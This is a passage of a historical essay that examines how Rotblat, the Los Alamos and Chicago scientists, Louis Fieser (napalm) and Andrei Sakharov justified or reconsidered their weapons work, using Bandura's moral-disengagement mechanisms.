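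Early in 1939 Rotblat saw that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible. In his essay, quoted by The Independent, he wrote that his first reflex was to put the idea out of his mind, like a person ignoring the first symptoms of a fatal disease. This avoidance of a consequence kept him away from weapons work rather than easing him into it. Over the following months he reasoned that the Allies would need to build a bomb to deter Hitler from using his. That August he visited his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, and asked what he should do. Wertenstein told him to follow his own conscience, but said that he would not work on the bomb himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat proposed the project to Chadwick.

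Rotblat hesitated for months and took his doubts to someone who turned out to disagree with him, which looks much more like moral reasoning than disengagement. His reason, deterrence, was also unusually narrow, because it justified an Allied bomb only if Germany had one or soon would.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and was soon uneasy. The American effort was so enormous that he doubted Germany could match it while losing the war. But he couldn't rule out a German shortcut, so he stayed. The revision test allows for this, because even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly could justify building the bomb. He was also better informed than most of his colleagues. Chadwick had told him about strange German constructions on the Channel coast and asked whether the Germans might be preparing to poison London with radioactive material. He calculated that they could not produce enough.

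In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living, and made a remark about the Soviet Union that shocked him. Rotblat later reported it in at least three forms. In the 1985 version, Groves said the "real purpose" of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat added that he was giving the meaning and perhaps not the exact words. He told Sherwin that Groves had said "one purpose." In another statement, which Truthout quotes, he gave the phrase as "the whole purpose" and said he still remembered the words. The variation matters because a project with several purposes could still have been a defense against Germany.

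Whatever Groves said about the Soviets, Rotblat stayed for another eight months. He told Sherwin that he decided to leave after Chadwick came to Los Alamos in October 1944 with intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. So the remark troubled him, but he acted only when he learned that his reason for being there was gone.

### Complications in his story

In 2012 Wellerstein heard Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown give a more complicated account of Rotblat's departure, arguing that Chadwick had pushed him out. Wellerstein reported this before he had read Brown's book. Rotblat's wife was trapped in Poland, he had refused to become a British citizen, and Groves had admitted him to the project only as an exception. Late in 1944 some French scientists on the Canadian side of the project wanted to visit Paris, where their old chief was a known Communist, and the Americans and British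 quarreled over it. Chadwick then had a reason to remove everyone who was not British from his team.

That dispute surfaced in December. If Rotblat was right about October, he had asked to leave before it began, so the dispute can only have made others more willing to release him. Sherwin was surprised by the date, because Alsos did not find its direct evidence until the following month. But the British had been confident since 1943, and Chadwick, who headed their mission, could have known without Alsos. Rotblat also remembered that Chadwick was unhappy about his request and expected it to cause trouble with the Americans, which suggests that Chadwick was not trying to push him out. Rotblat's papers might have helped settle the question, but the box he packed them in disappeared from a train between Washington and New York.

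Brown's other points are harder to dismiss. Rotblat warned in 1985 that he was leaving out personal elements, and that this did not mean they were unimportant. After the war he kept teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British bomb. He passes the revision test because he reconsidered his work when his reason for doing it no longer applied. But he probably also wanted to find his wife, and his break with weapons was more gradual than in the legend.

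When Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, security officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He used the dates to refute the accusation, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without learning that he no longer thought the work was justified.

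### The reasons his colleagues gave for staying

Rotblat asked in his essay why other scientists who had feared Germany did not quit too, and he listed the answers he had heard.

Scientists most often cited curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Curiosity is a motive rather than one of Bandura's mechanisms, but postponing the debate is closer to one. It let scientists set aside the harm until the technical question was answered, which is a mild distortion of consequences. It also left very little time for debate, because the test took place three weeks before Hiroshima, when officials had already chosen how to use the weapon.

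Other scientists accepted the argument that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and they meant to work against any further use after the war. This argument may have been correct, but it also combined moral justification with advantageous comparison, as Haber's argument to Hahn had.

Some scientists agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. None of the eight mechanisms describes them well. They had judged the work wrong by their own standards and carried on out of self-interest, so their self-sanctions may still have been working. One resignation among hundreds would also have changed little, which could encourage diffusion of responsibility, but Rotblat does not report that anyone gave this reason.

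He thought that all these people were a minority. Most scientists, he wrote, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. If he was right, they were displacing responsibility. But he could hardly have known what most of them felt, because he was not free to discuss the matter after he announced his decision. His list rests on earlier conversations and on others held much later. He also wrote that he could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

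Fear of Germany brought these scientists to Los Alamos, but none of the reasons he lists for their staying depends on an enemy having a bomb.

### Wilson and Feynman on not reconsidering

Robert Wilson, who headed the experimental physics division at Los Alamos, came from a Quaker pacifist background and later regretted that he had not left the project. "I can't understand why I didn't," he said of stopping work after Germany surrendered, explaining that the idea "was not in the air." In an article for the 25th anniversary of the first test, he wrote of reexamining his part in the work after Germany's defeat, "The thought never occurred to me," and added that as far as he knew, none of his friends had raised it either.

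Wilson organized a meeting at Los Alamos on "the impact of the gadget on civilization." According to Truthout, Oppenheimer attended most such discussions and argued that the project should continue even after Germany's defeat. He said people would find ways to control the bomb only if they knew how terrible it was, so the United States had to use it publicly. Wilson let himself be persuaded by this argument.

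Oppenheimer would not have argued for continuing unless the alternative had come up, which is hard to reconcile with Wilson's recollection that the thought of stopping never occurred to anyone. Perhaps Wilson had considered whether the project should continue but never whether he should stay on it. Or perhaps Oppenheimer's argument had already settled the matter for him, so that the surrender in May prompted no new decision. In either case, Wilson's recollection is less reliable than it sounds.

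Wilson knew of nobody who had left. Rotblat had done exactly what Wilson later wished he had done himself, but the cover story hid this from Wilson. Secrecy kept people ignorant about Germany, and it also made the staff look unanimous.

Richard Feynman, one of the youngest group leaders at Los Alamos, gave a simpler explanation. Byers reports that the BBC asked him shortly before his death how he felt about his part in the project. He replied, rather ruefully, that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. He was describing absorption in the task, which Bandura classes as diffusion of responsibility when the work is routine. But Feynman's work was not routine, and he did not say that anyone else was responsible.

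Los Alamos staff still worked under deadline pressure after the German threat ended, and such pressure feels much the same whether it comes from an enemy or a superior. According to Byers, the laboratory was rushing to assemble the bombs in 1945, even though its staff knew that Japan lacked the resources to make one.

### What people at Los Alamos wrote in 1945

Documents from that summer suggest that at least some people at Los Alamos thought about the matter. Leo Szilard, a physicist in Chicago who had helped start the American project, was collecting support for a moral protest against using the bomb on Japan. He approached Edward Teller, later famous for the hydrogen bomb. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) explained why he would do nothing.

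Teller did not mention Germany. He wrote, "I worked because the problems interested me," and denied that duty had brought him into the work. If that was true, the revision test does not apply to him, because his reason for the work had not lapsed. He did not claim a good conscience either, and told Szilard that the work was so terrible that no amount of protest would save their souls.

He then gave three arguments for not intervening. He argued that individual weapons could not be outlawed, so the only hope was to abolish war. He also thought people had to learn the facts, and that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for that purpose. Finally, he said the accident of having invented "this dreadful thing" gave the scientists no right to a voice in its use, since that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole.

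The argument that combat would educate the public is a moral justification, much like Oppenheimer's. The argument about responsibility is an odd case of displacement, because the public, who were to take over the responsibility, did not know that the bomb existed. Teller saw this problem and called for an end to secrecy, but only when the military situation allowed it. In practice, that meant after the bomb had been dropped, when others had already made the decision for which the public was to be responsible.

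Two transcriptions of the letter differ on a word that is important to the revision test. In the published text, dated 4 July, Teller writes that if Szilard convinced him, he should "quit working." Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, transcribes a copy from Oppenheimer's papers, dated 2 July, as "keep working." Teller was naming something that would change his mind if he wrote "quit," but declaring that no moral argument could if he wrote "keep." "Quit" is more likely, because he had just written that duty could keep him out of such work but could not bring him into it. In his commentary, Wellerstein also takes Teller to mean that morality could have stopped him.

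Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter with a note saying he believed they agreed on the main points, so he was not writing only for Szilard. Still, the letter is much better evidence than his memoirs. In the memoirs, written some five decades later, he withdrew the word "terrible" and said that releasing the bomb had been the scientists' job. He added that this had become clearer to him when he learned how far the Soviet Union had got with its own bomb. He had not cited any rival when he justified himself in 1945.

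The government had also asked for advice from a Scientific Panel made up of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel's report of 16 June, described disagreement among their fellow scientists, some of whom favored a demonstration and others military use. The panel sided with military use, citing an obligation to help save American lives, and saw "no acceptable alternative." In the final paragraph, the members wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems.

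In that paragraph, the panel disclaimed competence on the question it had just answered. This could be read as displacement of responsibility, but physicists had no special competence in ending wars, and admitting that is not the same as denying accountability. The panel gave definite advice, and Oppenheimer signed it on the members' behalf.

Their treatment of the demonstration is more troubling. Whether a harmless explosion could impress the Japanese government was partly a technical question, and they were among the people best qualified to answer it. They wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Wellerstein points out that the project's scientists put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and none into working out how a bomb might end the war without bloodshed. People can overlook an alternative if they never work out how to carry it out. Teller later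 wrote in his memoirs that the scientists should have worked out the technical changes needed for a demonstration over Tokyo and sent them to the president.

People at Los Alamos usually called the bomb the "gadget." The word is a euphemism, since it makes a weapon sound like a kitchen device, and like the German "disinfection crews" it was useful for secrecy. It probably did little to weaken the moral judgment of people who knew exactly what the gadget was for. Wilson used it in the title of a meeting about the bomb's effect on civilization, so it didn't keep him from thinking about that effect. When these scientists argued about morality on paper, they wrote "weapon" and "dreadful thing." They had nothing like the specialized vocabulary that later nuclear strategists developed. The euphemism may have mattered more in the workshop, where people used it all day without arguing, but their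 habit of using it doesn't show what they felt.

### The scientists who did reconsider

At the project's laboratory in Chicago, the end of the German threat led to organized dissent. The émigré physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven, including Szilard, and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* on 11 June that the main motive for the American effort had been the knowledge that Germans were working on a bomb and would not hesitate to use it. They said they had lived in apprehension of this "to the last day of the European war." They expected some people to find it strange that scientists who had started the weapon were reluctant to try it out, and answered that they had built it in such haste because of Germany.

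The committee also explicitly rejected displacement of responsibility. It wrote that scientists had once been able to disclaim direct responsibility for the use of their discoveries, but could no longer do so because the danger was now infinitely greater. Neither the committee nor the Scientific Panel claimed political expertise, but only the Panel treated this as a reason to say little. Disclaiming political expertise is therefore poor evidence of moral disengagement on its own.

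In the Franck Report, Chicago scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They argued mainly that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of the bomb and set off an arms race. Military censors later blacked out one sentence, which Wellerstein (2012) recovered from an original copy in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. It reads roughly that other nations might come to regard the United States as a "nascent Germany," though he is not certain of the word "nascent." This reverses advantageous comparison, because the scientists used the comparison with Germany against their own side.

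The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History records that Compton forwarded the report with a note complaining that its writers had not mentioned the probable net saving of lives. They had mentioned it, but argued that other losses might outweigh it. The panel rejected their proposal four days later.

In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) wrote that the signers had feared an atomic attack on the United States, whose only defense might have been to strike back with atomic bombs of its own. With Germany defeated, he wrote, "this danger is averted," and so they had decided to speak. Szilard and his 69 co-signers, all from Chicago, thus stated the revision test in their own words. In a covering letter, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, Szilard (1945) said that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations."

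Both documents allowed for using the bomb under certain conditions. The petition required that the United States first publish its surrender terms and that Japan refuse them. The Franck committee accepted possible use after a demonstration and an ultimatum, provided that the United Nations and the American public approved. It also argued that if international control proved impossible, the country should delay revealing the bomb to lengthen its lead, which applied the rival-threat narrative to a new rival. Neither group called for scientists to stop work. Unlike Rotblat, who had reconsidered whether to help make the weapon, they reconsidered how the government should use it.

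Chicago and Los Alamos were both part of the Manhattan Project when Germany surrendered. Byers thinks workload explains much of the difference between them. Chicago had largely solved its main problems by 1944, so its scientists had time to talk about the postwar world, while Los Alamos was rushing to finish. That fits Feynman's recollection. But Chicago also had Franck and Szilard, and Los Alamos had Oppenheimer, who was persuasive and wanted the bomb used. The younger Chicago scientists also showed some courage by holding seminars even though the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

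Dissent carried risks. On 4 July 1945, Groves asked a British official to help him collect facts about Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence*). Later lists in the government's files sort the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. Silence at Los Alamos is therefore weak evidence that people there had no doubts.

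Fear of Germany appears in the Franck Report and in Szilard's petition, which both opposed a surprise attack, but not in Teller's letter or the Scientific Panel's report, which supported military use. Four documents are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the explanation that scientists who had been motivated by the German threat noticed when it ended, while those who wanted to go ahead no longer had a use for it as a justification.

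### Japan as a new reason

A scientist could have stayed at Los Alamos out of a sincere wish to end the war with Japan. American troops were still fighting on Okinawa in June 1945, and planners had set the invasion of Japan's home islands for 1 November and expected massive loss of life. This reason for working on the bomb also predated 1945, because the United States had been fighting Japan for as long as it had been fighting Germany. A scientist who had joined because of both wars still had one of his original reasons after the German threat ended, so he does not fail the revision test by staying.

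The argument was stronger than Haber's in one respect, because Japan had no prospect of copying the bomb. But it was weaker in another, because some American commanders, according to Byers, already believed in early June 1945 that blockade and bombing could force a surrender without an invasion. An official survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would in all probability have surrendered before November 1945 even without the atomic bombs. Historians still dispute that conclusion, and a finding from 1946 does not show that the scientists were insincere if they believed in July 1945 that an invasion was coming.

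For people who had joined to deter Germany, however, the shift to Japan changed the purpose of the work. A deterrent is meant to stay unused, but a bomb meant to end the war with Japan would have to be dropped, most likely on a city. Killing tens of thousands of people, once a remote possibility, was now the plan. Accepting the first purpose did not mean accepting the second, as Goudsmit's surprise at the major's answer shows.

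A fresh judgment would have had to take account of that change by comparing the likely deaths in a bombed city with those in an invasion, and by considering alternatives such as a demonstration, a blockade and published surrender terms. The Franck committee did much of this and opposed a surprise attack, while the Scientific Panel did some of it and came out in favor. Disagreeing with the committee is not a sign of disengagement, and the panel at least gave its reasons before the bombing. By the test, its members reconsidered and found another reason to go on, although they did so quickly and hardly examined the option they were best qualified to study.

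Wilson is harder to classify. He accepted Oppenheimer's new reason, later argued for a demonstration in an uninhabited area, and became deeply depressed at the news of Hiroshima. He clearly still had moral concerns, but he seems to have judged the use of the bomb repeatedly without judging his own part in it until it was too late to matter. Feynman, by his own account, lost his original reason for the work and did not replace it. His is the clearest failure of the test at Los Alamos, and the one that depended least on any argument about an enemy.

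Replacing one justification with another is more suspicious when every new one supports the same conduct. Over three years, the case for the bomb moved from deterring Germany to defeating Japan, educating the public and restraining the Soviet Union, and each reason supported finishing the bomb. But that sequence describes the project as a whole. Different people held these reasons at different times, and some held several from the start. In a passage that *The Race for the Bomb* quotes, Wellerstein argues that the project's goals shifted gradually from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon, so Szilard seemed to have changed his mind when it was the project that had changed. On that view, the people whose conduct most needs explaining are those who joined for deterrence and never noticed the shift.

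After the war, people again cited the German threat to justify the bomb. In *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, which discusses a popular play about the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, Wellerstein (2016) criticizes the common belief that the Allies only narrowly won a race against a Nazi bomb. He says that people use this belief to "paper over the moral questions" on the American side. Fear of Germany had been a good reason to start building the bomb. It could not explain why the United States bombed Hiroshima three months after Germany surrendered, but it was easier to defend than curiosity, deadlines or a general's concern for reputations.

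## Louis Fieser and napalm

Napalm is gasoline thickened into a gel that sticks to whatever it hits and keeps burning. Chemists under Louis Fieser at Harvard University developed it early in 1942, and three years later American bombers used it to burn Japanese cities. Fear of a German or Japanese version does not seem to have driven the work. If it did not, any moral disengagement in Fieser's case must have come from something other than a race for the weapon.

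In *The Scientific Method*, Fieser (1964) presented his bombs and a squirrel-proof bird feeder as entertaining examples of problem-solving. He published the book before the protests against napalm in Vietnam, so he had little reason to defend himself or show remorse. By 1967, he was summarizing his mail for *The New York Times* as "We thought you were a great guy, and now you're a bum" (quoted in RallyPoint's *Napalm*, an interview with a historian of the weapon).

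### An enemy but no race

Fieser had an enemy in mind. He began his account in 1940, when German armies were overrunning France and American scientific leaders expected their own country to be drawn into the war. That October, the National Defense Research Committee, a new government body for civilian war research, recruited him to work on explosives. Contakes and Jashinsky (2016), in *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work*, describe him as wanting to help his country resist an aggressor.

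Fieser did not give enemy incendiaries as a reason for his work, although Germany had dropped them on Warsaw in 1939 and on London from September 1940. He compared his own bombs with British and American ones. His rivals were du Pont and Standard Oil, whose chemists were working on gels for the same committee, and he called his chapter about them "A Fight to the Finish with Industrialists." When the judges preferred du Pont's gel in May 1942, his team held what he called a "disgust session" in a hotel bar. In July he had the pleasure of telling them that napalm had won.

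The Germans come up in two of Fieser's other projects. He thought of a gel-filled grenade for use against tanks, but American tanks were more vulnerable than German ones, so his worry about giving the Germans the idea was a reason to hold the weapon back. His laboratory also worked on the hormone cortisone, whose only military purpose came from a rumor that German airmen were taking extracts of adrenal glands. The Allies had captured a submarine carrying what they took to be such glands from Argentina, but after the war a German chemist told Fieser that the cargo had been liver for vitamin research. This was the only rival program that Fieser gave as a reason for any of his war work, and it concerned a medicine and probably did not exist.

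Fieser developed napalm for use against a wartime enemy, but he was not racing a rival to build it first. His case can therefore show what happened without a rival-threat narrative, but not what he would have done in peacetime.

### From poison gas to incendiaries

In the summer of 1941 the committee told Fieser to stop working on explosives and start on poison gases. He thought using gas was inhumane. He also doubted that anyone would use it in the coming war, and he wanted to do something of practical value. "But I swallowed my personal feelings," he wrote, and he hired a new group of chemists to do the work.

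They had to wait for special ventilation hoods. Meanwhile Fieser had become interested in incendiaries, because a material he had tested as a possible explosive turned out to burn well. He telephoned his superiors to ask whether he could use the new staff and money for incendiaries, and they agreed immediately.

Fieser had judged a weapon immoral but prepared to work on it anyway, out of a sense of duty and because he was ordered to. This is close to displacement of responsibility, though he did not claim that his superiors would answer for the result. Without the delay, he might well have spent the war on the kind of weapon Haber had defended. The telephone call also shows that he had more influence over his work than the order suggested.

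By November 1941 the group was filling bombs with gasoline thickened with natural rubber, but Japan gained control of the main rubber supplies when it entered the war. A few days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, an army officer asked the group to find a substitute. The group had one by February 1942, during what Lindley (2013) calls in *American Hellfire* a dark time of defeat and anxiety for America. It still had to turn the gel into a bomb that the army would accept.

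### What he said he had not foreseen

Fieser denied having foreseen how others would use napalm, and his denial became broader over time. In a 1971 statement that Contakes and Jashinsky quote, he said he had had "no thought about the use of napalm against non-military personnel," which covered only civilians. Lemann (1973), in *Napalm's Daddy 31 Years Later*, reports a denial that covered soldiers too. "We never thought of any anti-personnel use," Fieser said, explaining that they had been thinking of wooden structures and factories.

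Fieser's own memoir contradicts the broader denial. He inspected American tanks in November 1941 with the grenade in mind, and thought that flames drawn in through the air intake might make the crew compartment "uninhabitable." The following summer his group tested napalm bombs on a Harvard playing field, which Cambridge fire crews had flooded for the test, according to Harvard Magazine's *History of napalm origins at Harvard* (2013). A Navy captain complained that fumes had hung over the field for days and that seventeen officers had needed treatment. Fieser replied that this might be "an interesting commentary on the efficacy of this new munition." He doubted that the fumes were to blame, since his own men had worked much closer to the bombs without falling ill. He may have been joking, but the remark still treats a munition as something that hurts people.

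Other groups adapted napalm for flamethrowers, which soldiers used against other soldiers, and Fieser wrote in 1964 that his team had found this gratifying. He had probably not designed the gel with human bodies in mind, since his laboratory scored each mixture by how much of a standard wooden frame it destroyed.

### The model houses

The housing trials bear on the narrower denial, about civilians. By May 1942 the competing groups were testing their gels in imitation attics. Standard Oil's development company later had architects who had practiced in Germany and Japan design two groups of houses for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. One group was six adjoining German houses and the other was twelve two-family Japanese houses, built with wood chosen to match each country's lumber. According to Contakes and Jashinsky, the houses were modeled on working-class homes and had authentic furnishings,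 including children's toys.

The testers graded a fire A if two trained and equipped fire guards could not control it within six minutes, B if it would have destroyed the house when left alone, and C if it would not.

| Grade of fire, M-69 bomb | German houses | Japanese houses |
|---|---|---|
| A: beyond the fire guards' control | 37% | 68% |
| B: destructive if left alone | 16% | 13% |
| C: not destructive | 47% | 19% |

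The M-69 was the small napalm bomb later dropped on Japan by the millions. Fieser wrote that these and other Dugway tests were of considerable value in planning the bombing of Japan. Contakes and Jashinsky wonder whether he imagined that the houses would be empty when the bombs fell. That is unlikely, because the test fires were graded on the assumption that people would be there to fight them.

In December 1943 Fieser went to Dugway himself to test a weapon of his own in the model Japanese houses. A dentist named Lytle Adams had proposed dropping bats over Japan with tiny incendiaries attached, so that they would roost in houses and set them alight. When Fieser first assessed the plan in July 1942, he called it ingenious, and his objections concerned the incendiary. After the trials he calculated that each container would hold about 1,030 bats and that, if 14.5% of them started serious fires,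 each container would start 149. A bomber carrying 25 containers could start 3,725 fires. A cluster of M-69s filling the same space as one container would start about 40.

In his memoir, Fieser asked readers to imagine bombers releasing bats over Tokyo from midnight, with the incendiaries timed to start "popping all over the city at 4 a.m." "An attractive picture?" he asked, and answered that everyone on the project had thought so. Most people would have been asleep at home at that hour. Officials canceled the project, and Fieser guessed that they feared accusations of starting biological warfare. "But the job was done very effectively by M-69s," he added.

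He also wrote a manual for saboteurs in the winter of 1944–45, which states that fire is "lethal and terrifying to both military and civilian personnel." Fieser complained that editors had spoiled some of the writing, so the sentence may not be entirely his, but he reprinted it in 1964 without objection. He finished the manual in early March 1945, within days of a raid on Tokyo on what may have been the deadliest night of war in history.

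Fieser's denial about civilians is therefore untrue of his later war work, and probably of everything after July 1942. His work in 1941 is harder to judge. Contakes and Jashinsky argue that he had the destruction of homes in mind from the start, but Fieser's account of that year is mostly about wooden test frames and a shipment of bombs for Manila. Their claim that he could have anticipated the destruction is better supported, since German and British bombers were already attacking cities. They also suspect that in 1941 he would have balked at designing bombs for Japanese housing. If so, he changed gradually, as Bandura describes, but over a short period, since he was calling the bat plan ingenious by the following summer.

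Fieser may still have been sincere in the 1970s. Weapons designers use "anti-personnel" for weapons aimed at people, so the term excludes a bomb meant to burn down a house, even with a family inside. According to Lemann, Fieser was bothered by the use of napalm in Vietnam to burn people rather than buildings. With that distinction, he could condemn its use against people and be proud of its use against buildings, though the people inside them burned too. This is distortion of consequences, and it could work without any conscious lie.

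### Who should rule on the uses

Fieser told Lemann that he need not be ashamed of discovering that a gelled fuel burns better than a liquid one. He said he would be the first to suggest outlawing its use against people, but asked how anyone could draw the line. He also asked, "Why should the investigator be called on to rule on the uses?" Part of this is a fair practical point, since an inventor can't control what an army does with a gel. The rest is displacement of responsibility, and it resembles the disclaimers that atomic scientists made in 1945.

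Yet Fieser had judged the uses of weapons several times. He had judged gas inhumane. In 1946 he lectured in Haifa about his wartime devices, including a grenade that American officers had rejected as too dangerous to their own side. After war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors, a chemist at the Weizmann Institute wrote to him, asking in veiled terms for details. Fieser "understood what was wanted" and sent a formula disguised in scientific language, having decided for himself that the Israelis should have napalm for this war. In June 1972, after reading that a napalm accident in Vietnam had killed or maimed 20 soldiers and civilians, he wrote to President Nixon urging an international agreement to outlaw napalm. Nixon's science adviser replied that its uses were "difficult to predict or control."

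Fieser made no such disclaimer in his 1964 account of the war work, where he took credit for the results and shared it generously with his team. He seems to have needed one only after people began to blame him. The disclaimer therefore shows how he answered his critics in 1973, but does very little to explain what let him do the work in 1942.

Lemann reports that Fieser had no regrets about inventing napalm and did not object to professors working on weapons in wartime. This is close to a statement that he would do the same again, but Fieser did not tell Lemann that, and by then he also wanted governments to give up napalm.

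Executives at Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the Vietnam War, could make the same excuse, and the chairman, Carl Gerstacker, did when he said that Dow was a supplier and "not a policy maker." Dow's president, Ted Doan, may have misjudged the war, but he did not displace responsibility. He wrote in 1967 that the company had made its own moral judgment of the government's long-range goals and supported them, and that it was willing to answer for that judgment if history proved it wrong.

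### Mechanisms that needed no race

The measurements Fieser and his colleagues chose are better evidence of moral disengagement during the work itself. They weighed charred wood, timed fire guards and estimated fires per bomber, and his calculation for the bats has no figure for deaths. These were sensible ways to compare incendiaries, but they also let a humane man spend years improving a weapon against cities without having to think about the people in them. Secrecy probably helped, since he wrote that he later heard very little about how the services had used his devices. Hahn had watched men die from his gas, whereas Fieser described burning barns in vivid detail but did not describe any burned people.

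Euphemisms were common too. Factory staff making firebombs for saboteurs called them "soap boxes," and a device for setting fire to oil around ships was the "City Slicker." "Soap boxes" protected a secret, but "City Slicker" was mainly a joke, and it is hard to feel guilty about a joke. Near the end of his chapters on bombs, Fieser regretted that the authorities had scrapped the costly molds for one of his best designs, then wrote that waste was only a minor charge against "the crime of war." Like Hahn, he blamed war in general and so held no particular person responsible.

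Competition with du Pont and Standard Oil put Fieser's group under something like the deadline pressure that Feynman remembered from Los Alamos. Competition isn't one of Bandura's mechanisms, but it kept the team focused on winning and working until 5 a.m. before a trial. Rivalry between laboratories can apparently absorb people as thoroughly as rivalry between countries.

Fieser's case shows distortion of consequences, euphemism and, later, displacement of responsibility, all without a narrative about the threat of a rival's weapon. The same mechanisms also appear among scientists who did fear a rival's weapon, but that isn't evidence that the fear produced them. It may have strengthened them, since a single case can't rule that out. Moral justification is harder to separate from the fear of a rival, because the war gave Fieser a worthy purpose whether or not the enemy had napalm.

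Fieser never argued that Germany or Japan would have made napalm first, or that they had left him no choice. These omissions may be more informative than what he did say. His silence in 1964 means little, since few people were then asking him to justify himself. By 1973 people were asking, and he answered by distinguishing the inventor of a weapon from its user.

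## Soviet nuclear weapons scientists

Soviet physicists knew a rival could build an atomic bomb because the United States had dropped two on Japan in August 1945. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says that Stalin and the leadership saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union. The physicists' rival-threat narrative therefore had a firmer factual basis than Haber's or the Manhattan Project's. The revision test is of little use here because the Americans kept their bombs and the threat remained.

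Andrei Sakharov, who designed the first Soviet hydrogen bombs and later became the country's best-known dissident, wrote at length in his *Memoirs* about his motives at each stage. He wrote little about the work itself because he kept his promise not to reveal military secrets. Edward Geist, who had examined a published collection of Soviet atomic documents, warned in a comment on Wellerstein's *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) that the memoirs are not always reliable. Sakharov also wrote them as an opponent of the state he had armed, which may have led him to date his doubts too early.

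### Why Sakharov wanted the bomb

In June 1948 the Soviet government assigned a group of Moscow physicists under Igor Tamm, including the 27-year-old Sakharov, to work on a hydrogen bomb. According to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, by August Sakharov had worked out the principle of the "layer cake," in which layers of light and heavy material surround an atomic charge. The design was first tested in August 1953 and yielded 400 kilotons.

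Andrei Sakharov later tried to explain his dedication to weapons work in passages that appear in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*. The chance to do "superb physics" was one reason, but the main one was "the inner certainty that this work was indispensable." He wrote that "a true war psychology" had possessed the group, which is plausible three years after a war that killed some 27 million Soviet citizens. He assumed that Stalin shared his goal of making the country strong enough to ensure peace. In a passage printed in the Luxembourg Forum's *The Intellectual Legacy of Academician Andrei Sakharov* (2020), he described his "most passionate dream," that thermonuclear weapons would deter war and never be used.

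This moral justification was based on parity, a rough balance of forces in which neither side can gain by attacking. Unlike Haber's argument for gas or Oppenheimer's for bombing Japan, it did not justify using the weapon. It resembled Rotblat's reason for going to Los Alamos.

Sakharov noticed that his position in those years had been "practically a mirror image" of Edward Teller's, with the countries exchanged and "peace and national security" in place of the communist menace. This similarity doesn't show that both men were rationalizing, because both could be right if they claimed that a balance is safer than anyone's monopoly. At least one would have to be wrong if each claimed that the world is safer when only his own country has the bomb. Sakharov's argument was mostly about balance, but he also believed at first that the Soviet state was "a breakthrough into the future," which made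 it easier to trust Stalin with the bomb.

### Which claims about the United States were accurate

By 1953, the United States had ten times as many atomic warheads as the Soviet Union and more than 1,800 bombers to carry them, according to Ilkaev (2021), *Эта работа* ("This Work"). Radii Ilkaev, honorary scientific director of the laboratory where Sakharov worked, gave these figures in a centenary lecture.

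The danger was smaller when Sakharov began. Carnegie Corporation (1995), in an account of Holloway's book, puts the American stockpile at 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, far too few to seriously threaten so large a country. It adds that the Americans devised no clear strategy for using the bombs to win concessions. Soviet leaders knew from the spy Klaus Fuchs how small the arsenal was, though Stalin still expected the Americans to threaten him with it. As a junior theorist in Tamm's group, Sakharov probably did not know the numbers, so he may have feared an attack more than his superiors did.

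Soviet intelligence also reported American work on a hydrogen bomb. The report was true but misleading, because the program that Tamm's group was racing hardly existed yet. The design the Americans were studying in 1948 would not have worked, as they realized in 1950. President Truman ordered an all-out effort only in January 1950, partly in response to the first Soviet atomic test.

Sakharov later undermined the claim that the Americans had left his country no choice. Fandom's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes him as saying that Soviet leaders would have seen any American decision to forgo the hydrogen bomb as either "a clever feint" or stupidity, and would have taken advantage of it in both cases. He said this in defense of Teller, whom he thought American academics had treated unfairly. But if he was right, the Soviet government would have built the weapon whatever the Americans did, so the American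 threat explains why Sakharov worked so willingly but not why the government wanted the bomb.

### Beria and the prisoners

Sakharov turned down bomb work in 1946 and again in 1947. He wrote that in 1948 "nobody bothered to ask my consent." In 1950, after a proposal from Lavrenty Beria himself, he moved to Sarov, a closed town the physicists called the Installation. Beria had headed the secret police and ran the atomic project. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Beria distrusted scientists because they would not always think what they were told to think.

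A physicist who defied Beria could reasonably expect to lose his freedom or his life. If he displaced responsibility onto Beria, he was partly right, because Beria did bear much of it. Coercion, however, excuses only what a person is forced to do. Beria could force a physicist to live behind barbed wire and do calculations, but he could hardly order him to invent the layer cake bomb design. Sakharov made the same distinction when he wrote that he had "no real choice" about joining, but that the absorption and energy he brought to the work "were my own."

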